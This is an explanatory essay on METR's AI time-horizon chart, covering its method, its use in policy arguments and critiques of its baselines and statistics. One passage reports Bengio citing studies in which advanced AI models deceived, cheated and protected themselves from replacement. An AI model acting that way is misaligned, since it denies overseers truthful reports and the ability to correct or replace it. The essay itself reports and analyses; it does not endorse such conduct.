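# Policy arguments that rest on a single AI trend chart, and whether several indicators make a stronger case

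## What is the METR time-horizon chart and how is it made?

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit organisation that tests how much AI models can do without human help. In March 2025 it published a chart that plots the length of the software tasks models could complete against the models' release dates. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to do it. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is at about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released early in 2025, is at about 50 minutes. People who want governments to act quickly on AI have cited the chart ever since, usually for its finding that the length has doubled about every seven months.

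Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the chart in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* to address a weakness of ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. Most benchmarks cover a narrow range of difficulty. Weak models score near zero and strong models soon score near 100 per cent, so a benchmark that suits one year's models cannot compare them with models from five years later. A score of 70 per cent also means little to anyone who has not seen the questions. Kwa and colleagues proposed measuring models in human working time instead, because everybody understands it and it ranges from seconds to months. Their measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a stated probability, usually 50 per cent. They added newer models and narrowed the title in a revised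 version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

### The tasks and the human times

METR tests every model on a fixed set of tasks, called a task suite. The 2025 suite had 170 tasks. Most, 97, came from the HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) collection and take a human from a minute to about 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and a 56-minute one is to write a script that converts data from one format into another. Seven more came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that take eight hours each. METR wrote the remaining 66, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), which take between one and 30 seconds. In one of them, the model has to pick out the shell script from a list of four files.

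The chart can reach back to 2019 only because it includes the tiny SWAA tasks. GPT-3 scored zero on the longer tasks. GPT-2 could not hold enough text at once to work with METR's testing software, so METR entered zeros for it on those tasks. On the SWAA tasks, GPT-2 scored 40 per cent and GPT-3 65 per cent, which is enough to place them on the chart.

METR then needed to know how long each task takes a person. For the longer tasks, it hired software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity professionals with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same environment as the models, and on the HCAST tasks METR paid them bonuses for success and for speed. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks. The more than 800 timed attempts took 2,529 hours in total.

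The human baseline for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* times. For two people who need 20 and 80 minutes, the geometric mean is 40 minutes and the ordinary average is 50. One very slow worker distorts the geometric mean less than the ordinary average, and Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicted the models' success better. The RE-Bench tasks all count as eight hours because the people who tried them had eight hours to score as high as they could. METR's researchers estimated times for 21 HCAST tasks that had no usable human time. Critics have objected to these estimates and to the omission of failed attempts.

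### From passes and failures to a horizon

The models attempt the same tasks. A language model on its own only produces text, so METR connects it to a scaffold, a program that runs the model's commands on a computer and shows it the results. In the 2025 study, each model attempted each task about eight times, and METR scored each attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks scored on a scale, METR set the pass mark at roughly human performance.

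Length turned out to predict the outcome well. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, the models of the time passed almost every task that takes a human under four minutes, and fewer than one in ten of those above about four hours. Between those lengths the success rate declines gradually. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians use for probabilities because it always stays between 0 and 1:

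P(success) = σ(α − β·log₂ t), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the human time in minutes, and log₂ t is the number of doublings from one minute to t, so it is 0 for one minute, 3 for eight minutes and about 5.9 for an hour. The number α sets the model's chance of success on a one-minute task, and β sets how steeply that chance falls each time the task doubles in length. METR (2026) explained the fitting in a March 2026 note, using slightly different symbols for the same curve. METR fits each model separately, choosing the values of α and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Tasks that resemble one another count for less, so a family of four similar puzzles has the same total weight as two independent tasks.

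The 50% horizon follows directly. σ(x) equals one half when x is 0, so the model has an even chance where α = β·log₂ t, and therefore

50% horizon = 2^(α/β)

A model with β = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 60 minutes has an α of 0.6 × log₂ 60, or about 3.54. At the 80% horizon, σ(x) equals 0.8, so x is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Solving 3.54 − 0.6·log₂ t = 1.39 gives log₂ t ≈ 3.6, so t is about 12 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. On tasks longer than an hour, the model's chance of success falls slowly, to 35% at two hours, 23% at four and 14% at eight.

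Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, so a claim that a model has "a one-hour horizon" is incomplete without the success probability. The horizon formula also assumes that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that this assumption fails for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes.

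Each horizon comes with a confidence interval, a range that shows how far chance could have moved the result. If METR repeated the whole exercise many times and calculated a 95 per cent interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals should contain the true value. METR cannot do this, so it imitates repetition with a method called the bootstrap. A computer draws a new random sample from the existing task families, then from the tasks within them, then from the runs on each task, and calculates the horizon again. It does this thousands of times, and the interval is the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the calculated horizons.

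METR's estimates have wide intervals. In its January 2026 figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes, with an interval from 32 to 106 minutes. The intervals are wider for stronger models, which pass most of the suite and leave few hard tasks for estimating the curve. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

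### The straight line

METR plots each model's 50% horizon against its release date and fits a straight line through the leading models. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so every doubling takes up the same height, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. On an ordinary axis, the early models would be too close to zero to see. If 50 minutes were ten centimetres high, GPT-2's two seconds would be less than a tenth of a millimetre high.

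A straight line on a logarithmic axis means that a quantity grows by the same factor each year, rather than by the same amount as it would on an ordinary axis. This is exponential growth, and the slope gives the doubling time, which here is the number of months the horizon of the best models takes to double. The doubling time can be roughly checked from the two ends of the original chart. The horizon rose from two seconds in early 2019 to 50 minutes in early 2025, a factor of 1,500, or between ten and eleven doublings. Over six years, that is roughly one doubling every seven months.

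The full calculation uses every leading model and gives nearly the same answer. In the revised paper, where the line extends to OpenAI's o3 at 110 minutes, the doubling time is 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240). The 80% horizon doubles every 204 days. Kwa and colleagues also tried a straight line on an ordinary axis and a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date, but both fitted the points poorly.

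METR's researchers have more confidence in the slope than in any single model's horizon, because some errors affect all the horizons alike. If the suite contains too many tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, which raises the whole line but barely changes its slope. METR calculated that if all the horizons were too long by a factor of ten, the date at which models reach a given length would shift by only about two years, since a factor of ten is a little over three doublings. An error in the doubling time matters much more. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, going from o1's horizon of 39 minutes to one working month (167 hours) takes 4.8 years at the past pace. Halving o1's horizon adds seven months to that, while doubling the doubling time adds another 4.8 years.

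In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line and projected a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. Their projection assumes that the trend continues and that results on the test tasks hold for real software work.

### What the number does not mean

METR explains on its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that the hours in "a two-hour time horizon" measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, not how long an AI can work alone. When an AI agent succeeds, it is typically several times faster than the human. Combining many small jobs does not lengthen the horizon. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up. In a truly long task, such as debugging a complicated system, each step depends on what the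 earlier ones revealed.

METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon it then estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always passed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had results that varied between attempts on the rest. So a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can reliably do half of all two-hour tasks, or that it has a 50% chance on each one. It is a weak guide to whether the model will complete a particular two-hour task.

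The horizon does not measure the share of jobs AI can do, and an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day's work in any occupation. The tasks come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several powers of ten. The human times come from people new to the project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. An employee who knows the code might need far less time. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can mark as right or wrong.

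### The larger suite of January 2026

By the end of 2025 the best models were passing so many of the 170 tasks that METR needed harder ones. In January METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which used the same method with 228 tasks. It had added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and corrected 53 others, often because a description was confusing or a model could pass by a trick. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

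METR re-tested 14 models and kept the earlier results for the three oldest. The estimated doubling time for the whole period since 2019 did not change, but the estimates for shorter periods fell. The last column below shows the newer doubling times as growth per year.

| Models released | Doubling time, first suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
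| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The two suites show different growth rates for largely the same models, so the difference does not come from a burst of new progress. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent while that of GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly from the old ones in how their difficulty is spread, and regards the new suite as better overall. The choice of starting year matters more than the choice of suite. A speaker can use METR's data to quote growth of either less than fourfold or seventeenfold a year, and the larger figure is based on the shortest period and the fewest models.

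The larger suite also soon reached its limit. In May 2026 METR added a notice that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and in November it published an updated chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

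## How did policy arguments come to rest on this chart?

METR published the chart together with a forecast. If the trend continued, Kwa and colleagues wrote in March 2025, AI agents would in under five years be able to do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. A forecast like that gives a policy argument a deadline. People who cite the chart rarely spell out the whole argument, but it runs roughly as follows:

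1. The time horizon is a sound measure of what AI models can do without human help.
2. The horizon of the best models has grown exponentially since 2019.
3. It will keep growing at about that rate for several more years.
4. Progress on METR's test tasks carries over to work that matters outside the test.
5. Models that can do such work bring serious risks.
6. Officials need time to prepare, so they must act before the horizon reaches a certain length, and therefore by a certain date.

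The chart directly supports the second premise. Nguyen and Fithian criticize how METR calculates individual horizons, but they don't challenge the exponential growth. The chart supports the first premise less directly. A meaningless number would be unlikely to double at regular intervals for six years, so the straight line is some evidence that METR measures something stable, though it may not be what people think it is.

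The chart supports the third premise only by showing that the trend has been regular so far. Beth Barnes, METR's co-founder and chief executive, is unsure how long it will continue, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article by Kevin Roose. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research for governments, describes several futures as plausible. In one, progress continues and AI systems in 2030 can do many professional tasks that take a human a month. In another, progress slows, as it did for antibiotics after the 1960s, once researchers had made the easy discoveries.

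The range of work that the fourth premise must cover depends on the risk in the fifth. Someone who fears mass unemployment needs the results to hold for accountants and truck drivers, whose work METR does not test. The results need to hold only for programming and machine learning, which is close to what METR tests, if the fear is that AI will speed up AI research. Fox relies on this narrower version in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a 2026 explainer for policymakers. Much of AI research is software engineering, so a chart of software tasks could give early warning of faster progress elsewhere.

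The chart provides no support for the fifth premise, the step from capability to risk. As Fox points out, a model with a long horizon could help a scientist find a drug or help a criminal make a pathogen. Its dot on the chart would be the same in either case, so arguing from the chart to danger requires other evidence.

The sixth premise depends on a date, which can be read from the chart only after someone has chosen a critical length and a doubling time. Suppose the critical length is a working month of 167 hours, and the starting point is the 12 hours that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Models would need 3.8 doublings to reach the critical length. They would get there in spring 2028 if each doubling took seven months, or in spring 2027 if each took three and a half, the faster pace that Fox sees since 2024. Even a firm date would not settle how long a law takes to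 pass or how much harm a bad law would do if passed early. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too soon, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive data.

### Who has used the chart, and for what

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whose research helped to found modern AI, was among the first to present the result to a general audience. He cited it in *The Catastrophic Risks of AI* (Bengio, 2025), a TED talk of 8 April 2025, less than three weeks after METR published it. He presented it as evidence that AI systems, though still weak at planning, were improving exponentially. The fifth premise in his argument rests on other studies he cited, in which advanced models had shown tendencies to deceive, to cheat and to protect themselves from replacement. Bengio already favoured slowing AI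 development before the chart appeared. In 2023 he had joined some 30,000 people in asking AI companies to wait six months before building their next models.

The same month, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group in Berkeley, published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The group's forecasters extended METR's trend to estimate when models would match the best human programmers. The dates they got also depended on their other assumptions.

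In January 2026 the president's Council of Economic Advisers reprinted the chart in the White House report *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), stating that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled every seven months for six years. The council concluded that AI was becoming able to manage larger and larger projects on its own. It also redrew the chart on a linear axis from zero to six hours, so the older models lie flat along the bottom and the recent ones rise steeply. The chart appeared alongside figures on investment, computing power, prices, company revenues and the number of firms using AI. The council favoured faster innovation and lighter regulation.

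The *International AI Safety Report* used METR's data the following month. More than 100 experts guided the report, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Its headline figure was cautious and used an 80% success rate. It said AI agents could now reliably complete some programming tasks that take a human about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Later in the text, it also gave the 50% horizon, which was two and a half hours at the time. The report warned that researchers poorly understand how benchmark results relate to real-world performance, and it made no policy recommendations.

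Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont drew the opposite conclusion from the White House's. In a Senate speech on 25 February 2026, he cited METR for the seven-month doubling, then announced a bill to ban new AI data centres (Congressional Record, 2026). He argued that a moratorium would give democracy a chance to catch up. METR's finding takes up one sentence of the speech. Most of the rest concerns harm and money: the $670 billion that four companies planned to spend on data centres in one year, executives' predictions that AI will replace most workers, an estimate from Sanders's own committee report that nearly 100 million American jobs could be lost within ten years, and a Stanford finding of a 16% relative fall in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. He also cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton on the danger that humans lose control of AI.

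Nguyen and Fithian write that the chart "helped catalyze advocacy for a slowdown" before the idea became front-page news in the United States in the summer of 2026, and they name Bengio and Sanders as examples. The two men's original statements support a weaker claim. Both used the chart to show how fast AI is advancing, but took their reasons for alarm from elsewhere. Sanders used it in one sentence and Bengio on one slide, although without METR's chart each would need another way to show that there is little time.

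Journalists gave the chart a larger role. Roose compared it to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, which held for more than 50 years. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, told Roose that the measurements had been "hugely influential" well beyond Silicon Valley. According to Roose, optimists see the chart as a sign that machines will soon do most of what skilled people do, others see it as a sign of approaching catastrophe, and chief executives have changed their companies' strategies because they think AI may replace whole departments.

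### The comparison with the Keeling Curve

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist who co-founded the AI research organisation Transluce, sees a more ambitious role for the chart. In *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*, Steinhardt (2026) compares it to the Keeling Curve, the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide that Charles David Keeling began on Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958. He counts that record, along with the record of global temperature, among the foundations of modern climate policy because it let everyone see that a problem existed and how fast it was growing. He thinks METR's time horizons can guide AI policy in the same way. Agents that complete week-long tasks unsupervised pose different problems from agents that can only do a few minutes' work, so a government that knows the trend can decide in advance at what point stricter rules should apply.

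One objection is that the two charts plot different kinds of things. Carbon dioxide has a concentration whether or not anyone measures it, and a chemist using another instrument on another mountain will get nearly the same number. Nguyen and Fithian object that a time horizon is a statistical estimate. It depends on which tasks METR chose, whom it paid to do them and what curve it fitted. One version of GPT-4 lost more than half its horizon only because METR changed the task suite.

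This objection is sound but matters less than it seems to. Global temperature is a statistical estimate too. Climate scientists compute it from thousands of stations, correcting for gaps and changes of instrument, and it has still guided policy. People came to trust it because several groups computed it separately and got similar results. METR's chart would need the same kind of confirmation.

Steinhardt concedes a worse problem for the comparison. Carbon dioxide was a natural thing to track because scientists understood how emissions cause warming, but for AI, he writes, the right quantity is "less obvious". Svante Arrhenius had calculated in 1896 how much warming extra carbon dioxide would cause, so Keeling's readers knew what a rising line meant. Nobody has a comparable formula for turning hours of time horizon into harm, so the fourth and fifth premises, which were largely in place for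 the Keeling Curve, were not in place for METR's chart.

Unlike the atmosphere, AI companies also react to being measured. According to The Star, OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's time horizons. In this respect the chart is more like Moore's law. Chip makers came to treat that prediction as the pace they had to keep, which helped make it true.

Steinhardt's examples from climate policy also show limits to what the chart could do, even if the comparison held. A regulator cannot fine a power station based on the Keeling Curve. Emissions trading schemes required continuous measurements at industrial sites, and American fuel-economy standards required the chassis dynamometer, a machine that simulates the resistance of the road so that every car gets the same test. Satellite images led oil and gas companies to repair major methane leaks within days because the images showed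 whose leaks they were. Steinhardt says people still need to build the counterparts for AI, such as standard evaluations and a way to account for the computing power that companies use. Although he is the best-known champion of METR's chart, he does not rely on it alone, and pairs it with Epoch AI's figures on training compute, which grows four- to fivefold a year.

### Why one chart might be enough

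Fox, a core writer of the *International AI Safety Report*, comes closer to that position. He writes that if an overworked policymaker had time to follow only one indicator, it should arguably be this one.

The chart appeals to policymakers partly because it measures AI progress by how long tasks take a person. By Fox's account, the best models in 2023 could do tasks that take a person a few minutes, and by early 2026 they could do tasks that take eight hours or more, such as building a complete software library. A minister can understand that without having seen a benchmark. Nguyen and Fithian consider this link to an outside scale the chart's key idea. They contrast the chart with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one number and is harder to interpret as a result.

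Extending the line also gives a prediction that anyone can check. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the best model a year from now should have a horizon about 3.3 times as long as today's best. If it falls well short, the failure will be obvious, which is true of few claims about AI. Fox advises policymakers to watch the slope more than the latest point, because whether the best horizon is really 12 hours or 16 hardly matters to a long-range plan.

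The dates produced by extending the line depend on how many hours count as a week. In Fox's projection, models reach tasks of a week in 2028, a month in 2029 and a year in 2031. Those dates fit a trend that starts at 12 hours in early 2026 if a week means 168 hours. If it means a 40-hour working week, the same trend reaches week-long tasks in early 2027. Two people who agree on every fact about AI can therefore give officials deadlines a year apart because they define a week differently.

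The best argument for relying on a single famous chart may be that opponents share it. Within about a month of each other, the White House cited the seven-month doubling in favour of faster development and Sanders cited it in favour of a halt. Because both sides accepted that AI was improving, they could argue about jobs, danger and the merits of a moratorium. If each had brought its own measure of progress, they could have spent the whole debate on whether AI was improving at all. The chart was therefore useful to the debate, although critics sometimes say that evidence that serves both sides must be empty.

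### What gets lost on the way

As the chart spread, people left out its qualifications. The two most important are that the tasks are software tasks and that the usual success rate is 50%.

| Source | Wording of the trend | Mentions software? | Mentions the success rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, summary, March 2025 | length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles in about 7 months | only in the forecast | no |
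| Bengio, April 2025 | "It's doubling every seven months" | no | no |
| White House, January 2026 | "doubling every 7 months for the past 6 years" | in the chart's title | in the chart's title |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | length doubles roughly every seven months | yes | yes |
| Congressional Record, February 2026 | length of tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every 7 months | no | no |

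Sanders's sentence omits both qualifications, but so does METR's own summary, which is almost the same. A politician is not careless for repeating an organisation's summary. Kwa and colleagues explain both points in the paper and later added "software" to its title, but by then the short version was already circulating.

Press reports made stronger claims. On the day of Sanders's speech, Sky News reported that AI is getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months, in a story that also appeared as Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026). The chart shows task length doubling, and METR has not defined any sense in which that means twice the ability. The story does explain later that a 50% success rate means failing as often as succeeding. Roose, in a careful and mostly sceptical article, wrote that the chart tracks tasks an agent can complete "reliably",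 but an agent that fails half the time is not reliable.

METR's staff have tried to discourage overreliance on the chart. Sydney Von Arx, a member of its technical staff, told Grace Huckins of MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph" in various ways, according to the journalist Derek Thompson. Huckins's February 2026 article called the chart the most misunderstood graph in AI, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) recommended the article as particularly nuanced. Joel Becker, also of METR, told Sky News that the staff were "increasingly nervous" about the measurements they were publishing because the range of possible values for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide. In the same interview he called the situation serious and said that progress appeared to be accelerating. He is unsure where the points on the chart belong, but he has so little doubt about the trend's direction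 that he has stopped paying into a pension.

Another worry is that the chart is most useful to the wrong people. Investors and AI companies can act on it at once, by moving money or by training models for longer tasks. The public can do little with it, and people who use AI every day already have a fair idea of its abilities. In January 2026 Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia cited METR's doubling time and wrote that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of agents on long tasks. If the chart draws more money into AI, it could speed up the progress that many of the chart's admirers want to slow.

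It is hard to establish how much the chart has influenced AI investment and development. Companies had already committed enormous sums to AI when METR published it in March 2025, and every model on the original chart was already out. The chart has also reached the Senate and the White House, where people can act for the public. But a legislator who wants to restrict AI needs all six premises, while an investor can make a profitable decision with only the first three and a little of the fourth.

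## Do the criticisms of the chart's data and statistics defeat it?

The first three premises of the policy argument depend on METR's measurements. Critics dispute several parts of these measurements, and an error in one part need not affect the others. Some dispute the level of the line, meaning how many minutes or hours METR credits to each model. Others dispute its slope, the shape of the curves that METR fits, or the extension of the line into the future. The critics are largely right about the level. The long-run slope, which most policy arguments use, holds up fairly well against their evidence, but the forecast is much less certain than a straight line suggests.

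### The people who timed the tasks

Nathan Witkin argues in his January 2026 article *Against the METR graph* that the chart "cannot be saved", mainly because of its human baselines. The baselines for the 97 HCAST tasks in the original suite come from 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. METR recruited participants mostly through its employees' professional contacts, and each attempted about four tasks on average. Witkin objects that a few acquaintances of METR's staff cannot represent software engineers in general, let alone "humans".

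He also objects that METR's pay rewarded slow work. METR paid $50 to $100 an hour, so a slower worker earned more on each task, and only the fastest person on a task received the bonus for speed. This objection is weaker than it looks, because people who completed a task earned less per hour if they went slowly. Success earned a bonus of half the hourly rate times the average time people took on the task. For someone on $75 an hour, the bonus on a task averaging two hours was $75. Finishing in two hours therefore paid $225, or about $112 an hour, while taking three hours paid $300, or $100 an hour. Going slowly increased a worker's earnings only if there was no other task to move on to, and according to Kwa and colleagues, there usually was. They describe contractors guessing quickly or giving up early to reach tasks on which they expected to earn more.

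Witkin's better evidence comes from the appendix of METR's own paper. METR gave contractors some real repairs to make to its internal software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintain it. METR also watched recordings of 50 attempts at its test tasks. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin concludes that a task METR rates at five hours might take an engineer with the right background only an hour. METR agrees on the direction of the error and warns on its results page that the human times are probably too long.

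Other choices make the times too short. METR counts only successful attempts, and fewer than half the attempts on the longer tasks succeeded. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, discussed this in a January 2026 note for METR on the limits of the method. If METR treated a failed six-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than six hours, the measured lengths would rise. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would also raise them, by about 25%.

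Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the contractors and got a human time horizon of about an hour and a half, although METR paid people for up to eight hours on a task. They think this figure is artificially low because many people gave up for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Still, it shows that the level of the line is weak evidence of whether a model is "as good as" a person with a given amount of time.

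### What a wrong baseline does to the line

Suppose Witkin is right and every human time is five times too long. Every model's true horizon is then a fifth of the measured one, and on a logarithmic scale that is a subtraction:

log₂(true horizon) = log₂(measured horizon) − log₂ 5

Since log₂ 5 is about 2.3, every model drops by 2.3 doublings, which lowers the line without changing its slope. At seven months per doubling, models reach any given task length about 16 months later than the chart shows. If the seven-month trend continues from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, models would reach 167 hours, a working month, in autumn 2029 instead of spring 2028.

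Witkin has heard this reply and thinks it fails, because the times need not all be wrong by the same factor. A very short task takes almost anyone about the same time, while a long one might shrink a great deal in the hands of the right expert. To see what that would do, suppose that true length rises only as the 0.8th power of measured length:

true length = k × (measured length)^0.8

log₂(true length) = log₂ k + 0.8 × log₂(measured length)

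The constant k again affects only the level, but the 0.8 changes the slope. Each measured doubling is now only 0.8 of a true doubling, so a true doubling takes 7 ÷ 0.8 = 8.75 months. If METR times one-minute tasks correctly, Opus 4.6's 12 hours become a little over three, and the trend reaches a working month in spring 2030.

That is a serious delay, but it would require a large error in METR's task lengths. Kwa puts the range of task lengths at roughly a factor of 10,000. For the exponent to be 0.8, METR would have to overstate the length of the longest tasks by about six times as much as the shortest. For the doubling time to be 14 months, the exponent would have to be 0.5, and the overstatement would have to be 100 times as large for the longest tasks as for the shortest.

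### Does the error grow with task length?

Where METR can compare contractors with people who know the code, the error shrinks as tasks get longer. In the internal repairs, three fixes that took maintainers five minutes took contractors 69, 81 and 93 minutes, or 14 to 19 times as long. A fix that took a maintainer 20 minutes took a contractor 113 minutes, or between five and six times as long, and the result was not good enough to use without changes. The contractors took roughly an hour to an hour and a half longer on each fix. This looks like a fixed amount of time spent getting to know unfamiliar software, which would distort short tasks the most.

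The same thing happened with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to public software projects. Its makers had people estimate how long each repair would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. Kwa and colleagues then timed contractors on six of the repairs. The contractors took 33 minutes (geometric mean) on four repairs estimated at about four minutes, roughly eight times the estimate, but only about two hours and ten minutes on two estimated at two hours. When Kwa and colleagues computed horizons from these estimates, the doubling time was around 70 days, against 143 days on METR's own tasks for models released in 2024. Correcting for the contractors' unfamiliarity with the code would therefore make the line steeper, the reverse of what Witkin expects.

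Ten timed repairs are too few to determine an exponent, and METR designs its test tasks to need less background than these repairs did. The comparisons also stop at about two hours. Beyond that, Witkin may well be right, since METR estimated rather than measured the human times for most of its longest tasks. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, found that 80% of METR's estimated times fall within a factor of four of the true length, and that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three. When times are this noisy, the largest tend to be too high. The longest tasks are therefore probably shorter than METR rates them, which makes the newest models look more capable than they are and hardly affects the old ones.

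Kwa passes on a related warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that if METR has systematically misjudged the long tasks, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. Korenblit refitted the data with an allowance for errors in the task times and still found that the line bends upwards in early 2024, but a line without a bend fitted almost as well. The long-run doubling time of seven months is therefore much better supported than the three or four months that some speakers quote for recent years, and Witkin's critique does little to weaken an argument that uses the slower figure.

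Witkin goes further. In the comments on his article in Transformer, a publication about AI, a reader suggested that the chart must contain some information and that people should work out how much. Witkin replied that the chart should not change anyone's views at all. He agreed that it is decent evidence that AI is improving at software engineering, but said that everyone already knew this and that the noise hides how fast. His evidence does not support the claim about noise. The largest discrepancy he cites is 18-fold, on a five-minute task. Across a 10,000-fold range of task lengths, only far larger errors that grew steadily with length could hide the difference between a doubling every seven months and one every two years.

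### Few tasks, and some that models may have seen

METR also had little data at the task lengths that mattered most for the best models. During 2025 their horizons rose through the range from one hour to four, and the original suite had only 14 tasks of that length. Passing one or two more of them could noticeably raise a model's measured horizon. METR repeated each task about eight times, but this gives much less information than attempts at eight different tasks, because a model's attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. Nguyen and Fithian found that all the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. If the attempts were independent, the figure would be about 60%.

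A few tasks can change a model's horizon by hours, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6. On four of the machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, it succeeded in 86 to 100% of its attempts, compared with 0 to 50% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. When Barry removed the tasks that METR has published, which include all the RE-Bench problems in the suite, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of those problems.

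Witkin suspects that models often did well on published tasks because the answers were in their training data. He reports that about a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. He traced 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's original suite and found 11 with public solutions and another ten in which the tasks themselves are public. But when Barry removed the published tasks, the 50% horizon changed by only 5 to 10% for most models, and sometimes it rose. Anthropic also told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the published tasks, and simple checks gave no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench problems. However, Barry counts only 18% of the HCAST tasks as public, so his test probably keeps some that Witkin would exclude. Even so, memorisation could explain the trend only if memorised answers made up a growing share of each new model's successes, and Opus 4.6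 was the only recent model whose horizon fell much in Barry's test.

The small sample matters most when comparing models released close together. The essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly more capable. Kwa agrees that the estimates are imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, and he writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. He sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10 or 20% ahead of the last one.

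Adding tasks narrows the uncertainty. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times the estimate with the first suite and 2.3 times with the larger one. Even the wider interval is tolerable for the trend since 2019, because a fourfold error is small compared with a rise of more than a thousandfold.

### The choice of curve and the correction of March 2026

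The strongest models now pass most of the suite, so their horizons depend heavily on the curve that METR draws through the results. Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation wrongly included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model's few failures are all on tasks near the long end, so a curve that is too flat falls to 50% at too long a task length and overstates the model's horizon. The same mistake tended to understate the horizons of weak models.

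METR's correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed the earlier ones less. A recent model's horizon quoted to a committee before March might therefore have been as much as a quarter too high. But if horizons double every seven months, a 20% cut delays the projected date for reaching a given horizon by only a little over two months, so the mistake only slightly weakens the argument for urgency.

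Barry also found a problem with the logistic curve, which assumes that a strong model almost never fails a very short task. Real models occasionally do, and a few such failures make the whole curve flatter. When Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved.

The table shows the changes he tried. The last column shows how much later models would reach a given length under each change, if each doubling takes seven months.

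| Change to METR's analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 11 h 59 min | none |
| Cap all task lengths at eight hours | 10–15% shorter | 1–2 months |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h | 3 months |
| Use other plausible curves | up to 35% shorter | up to 4 months |
| Correct for noise in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 5 months |
| Leave out published tasks | 7 h 11 min | 5 months |
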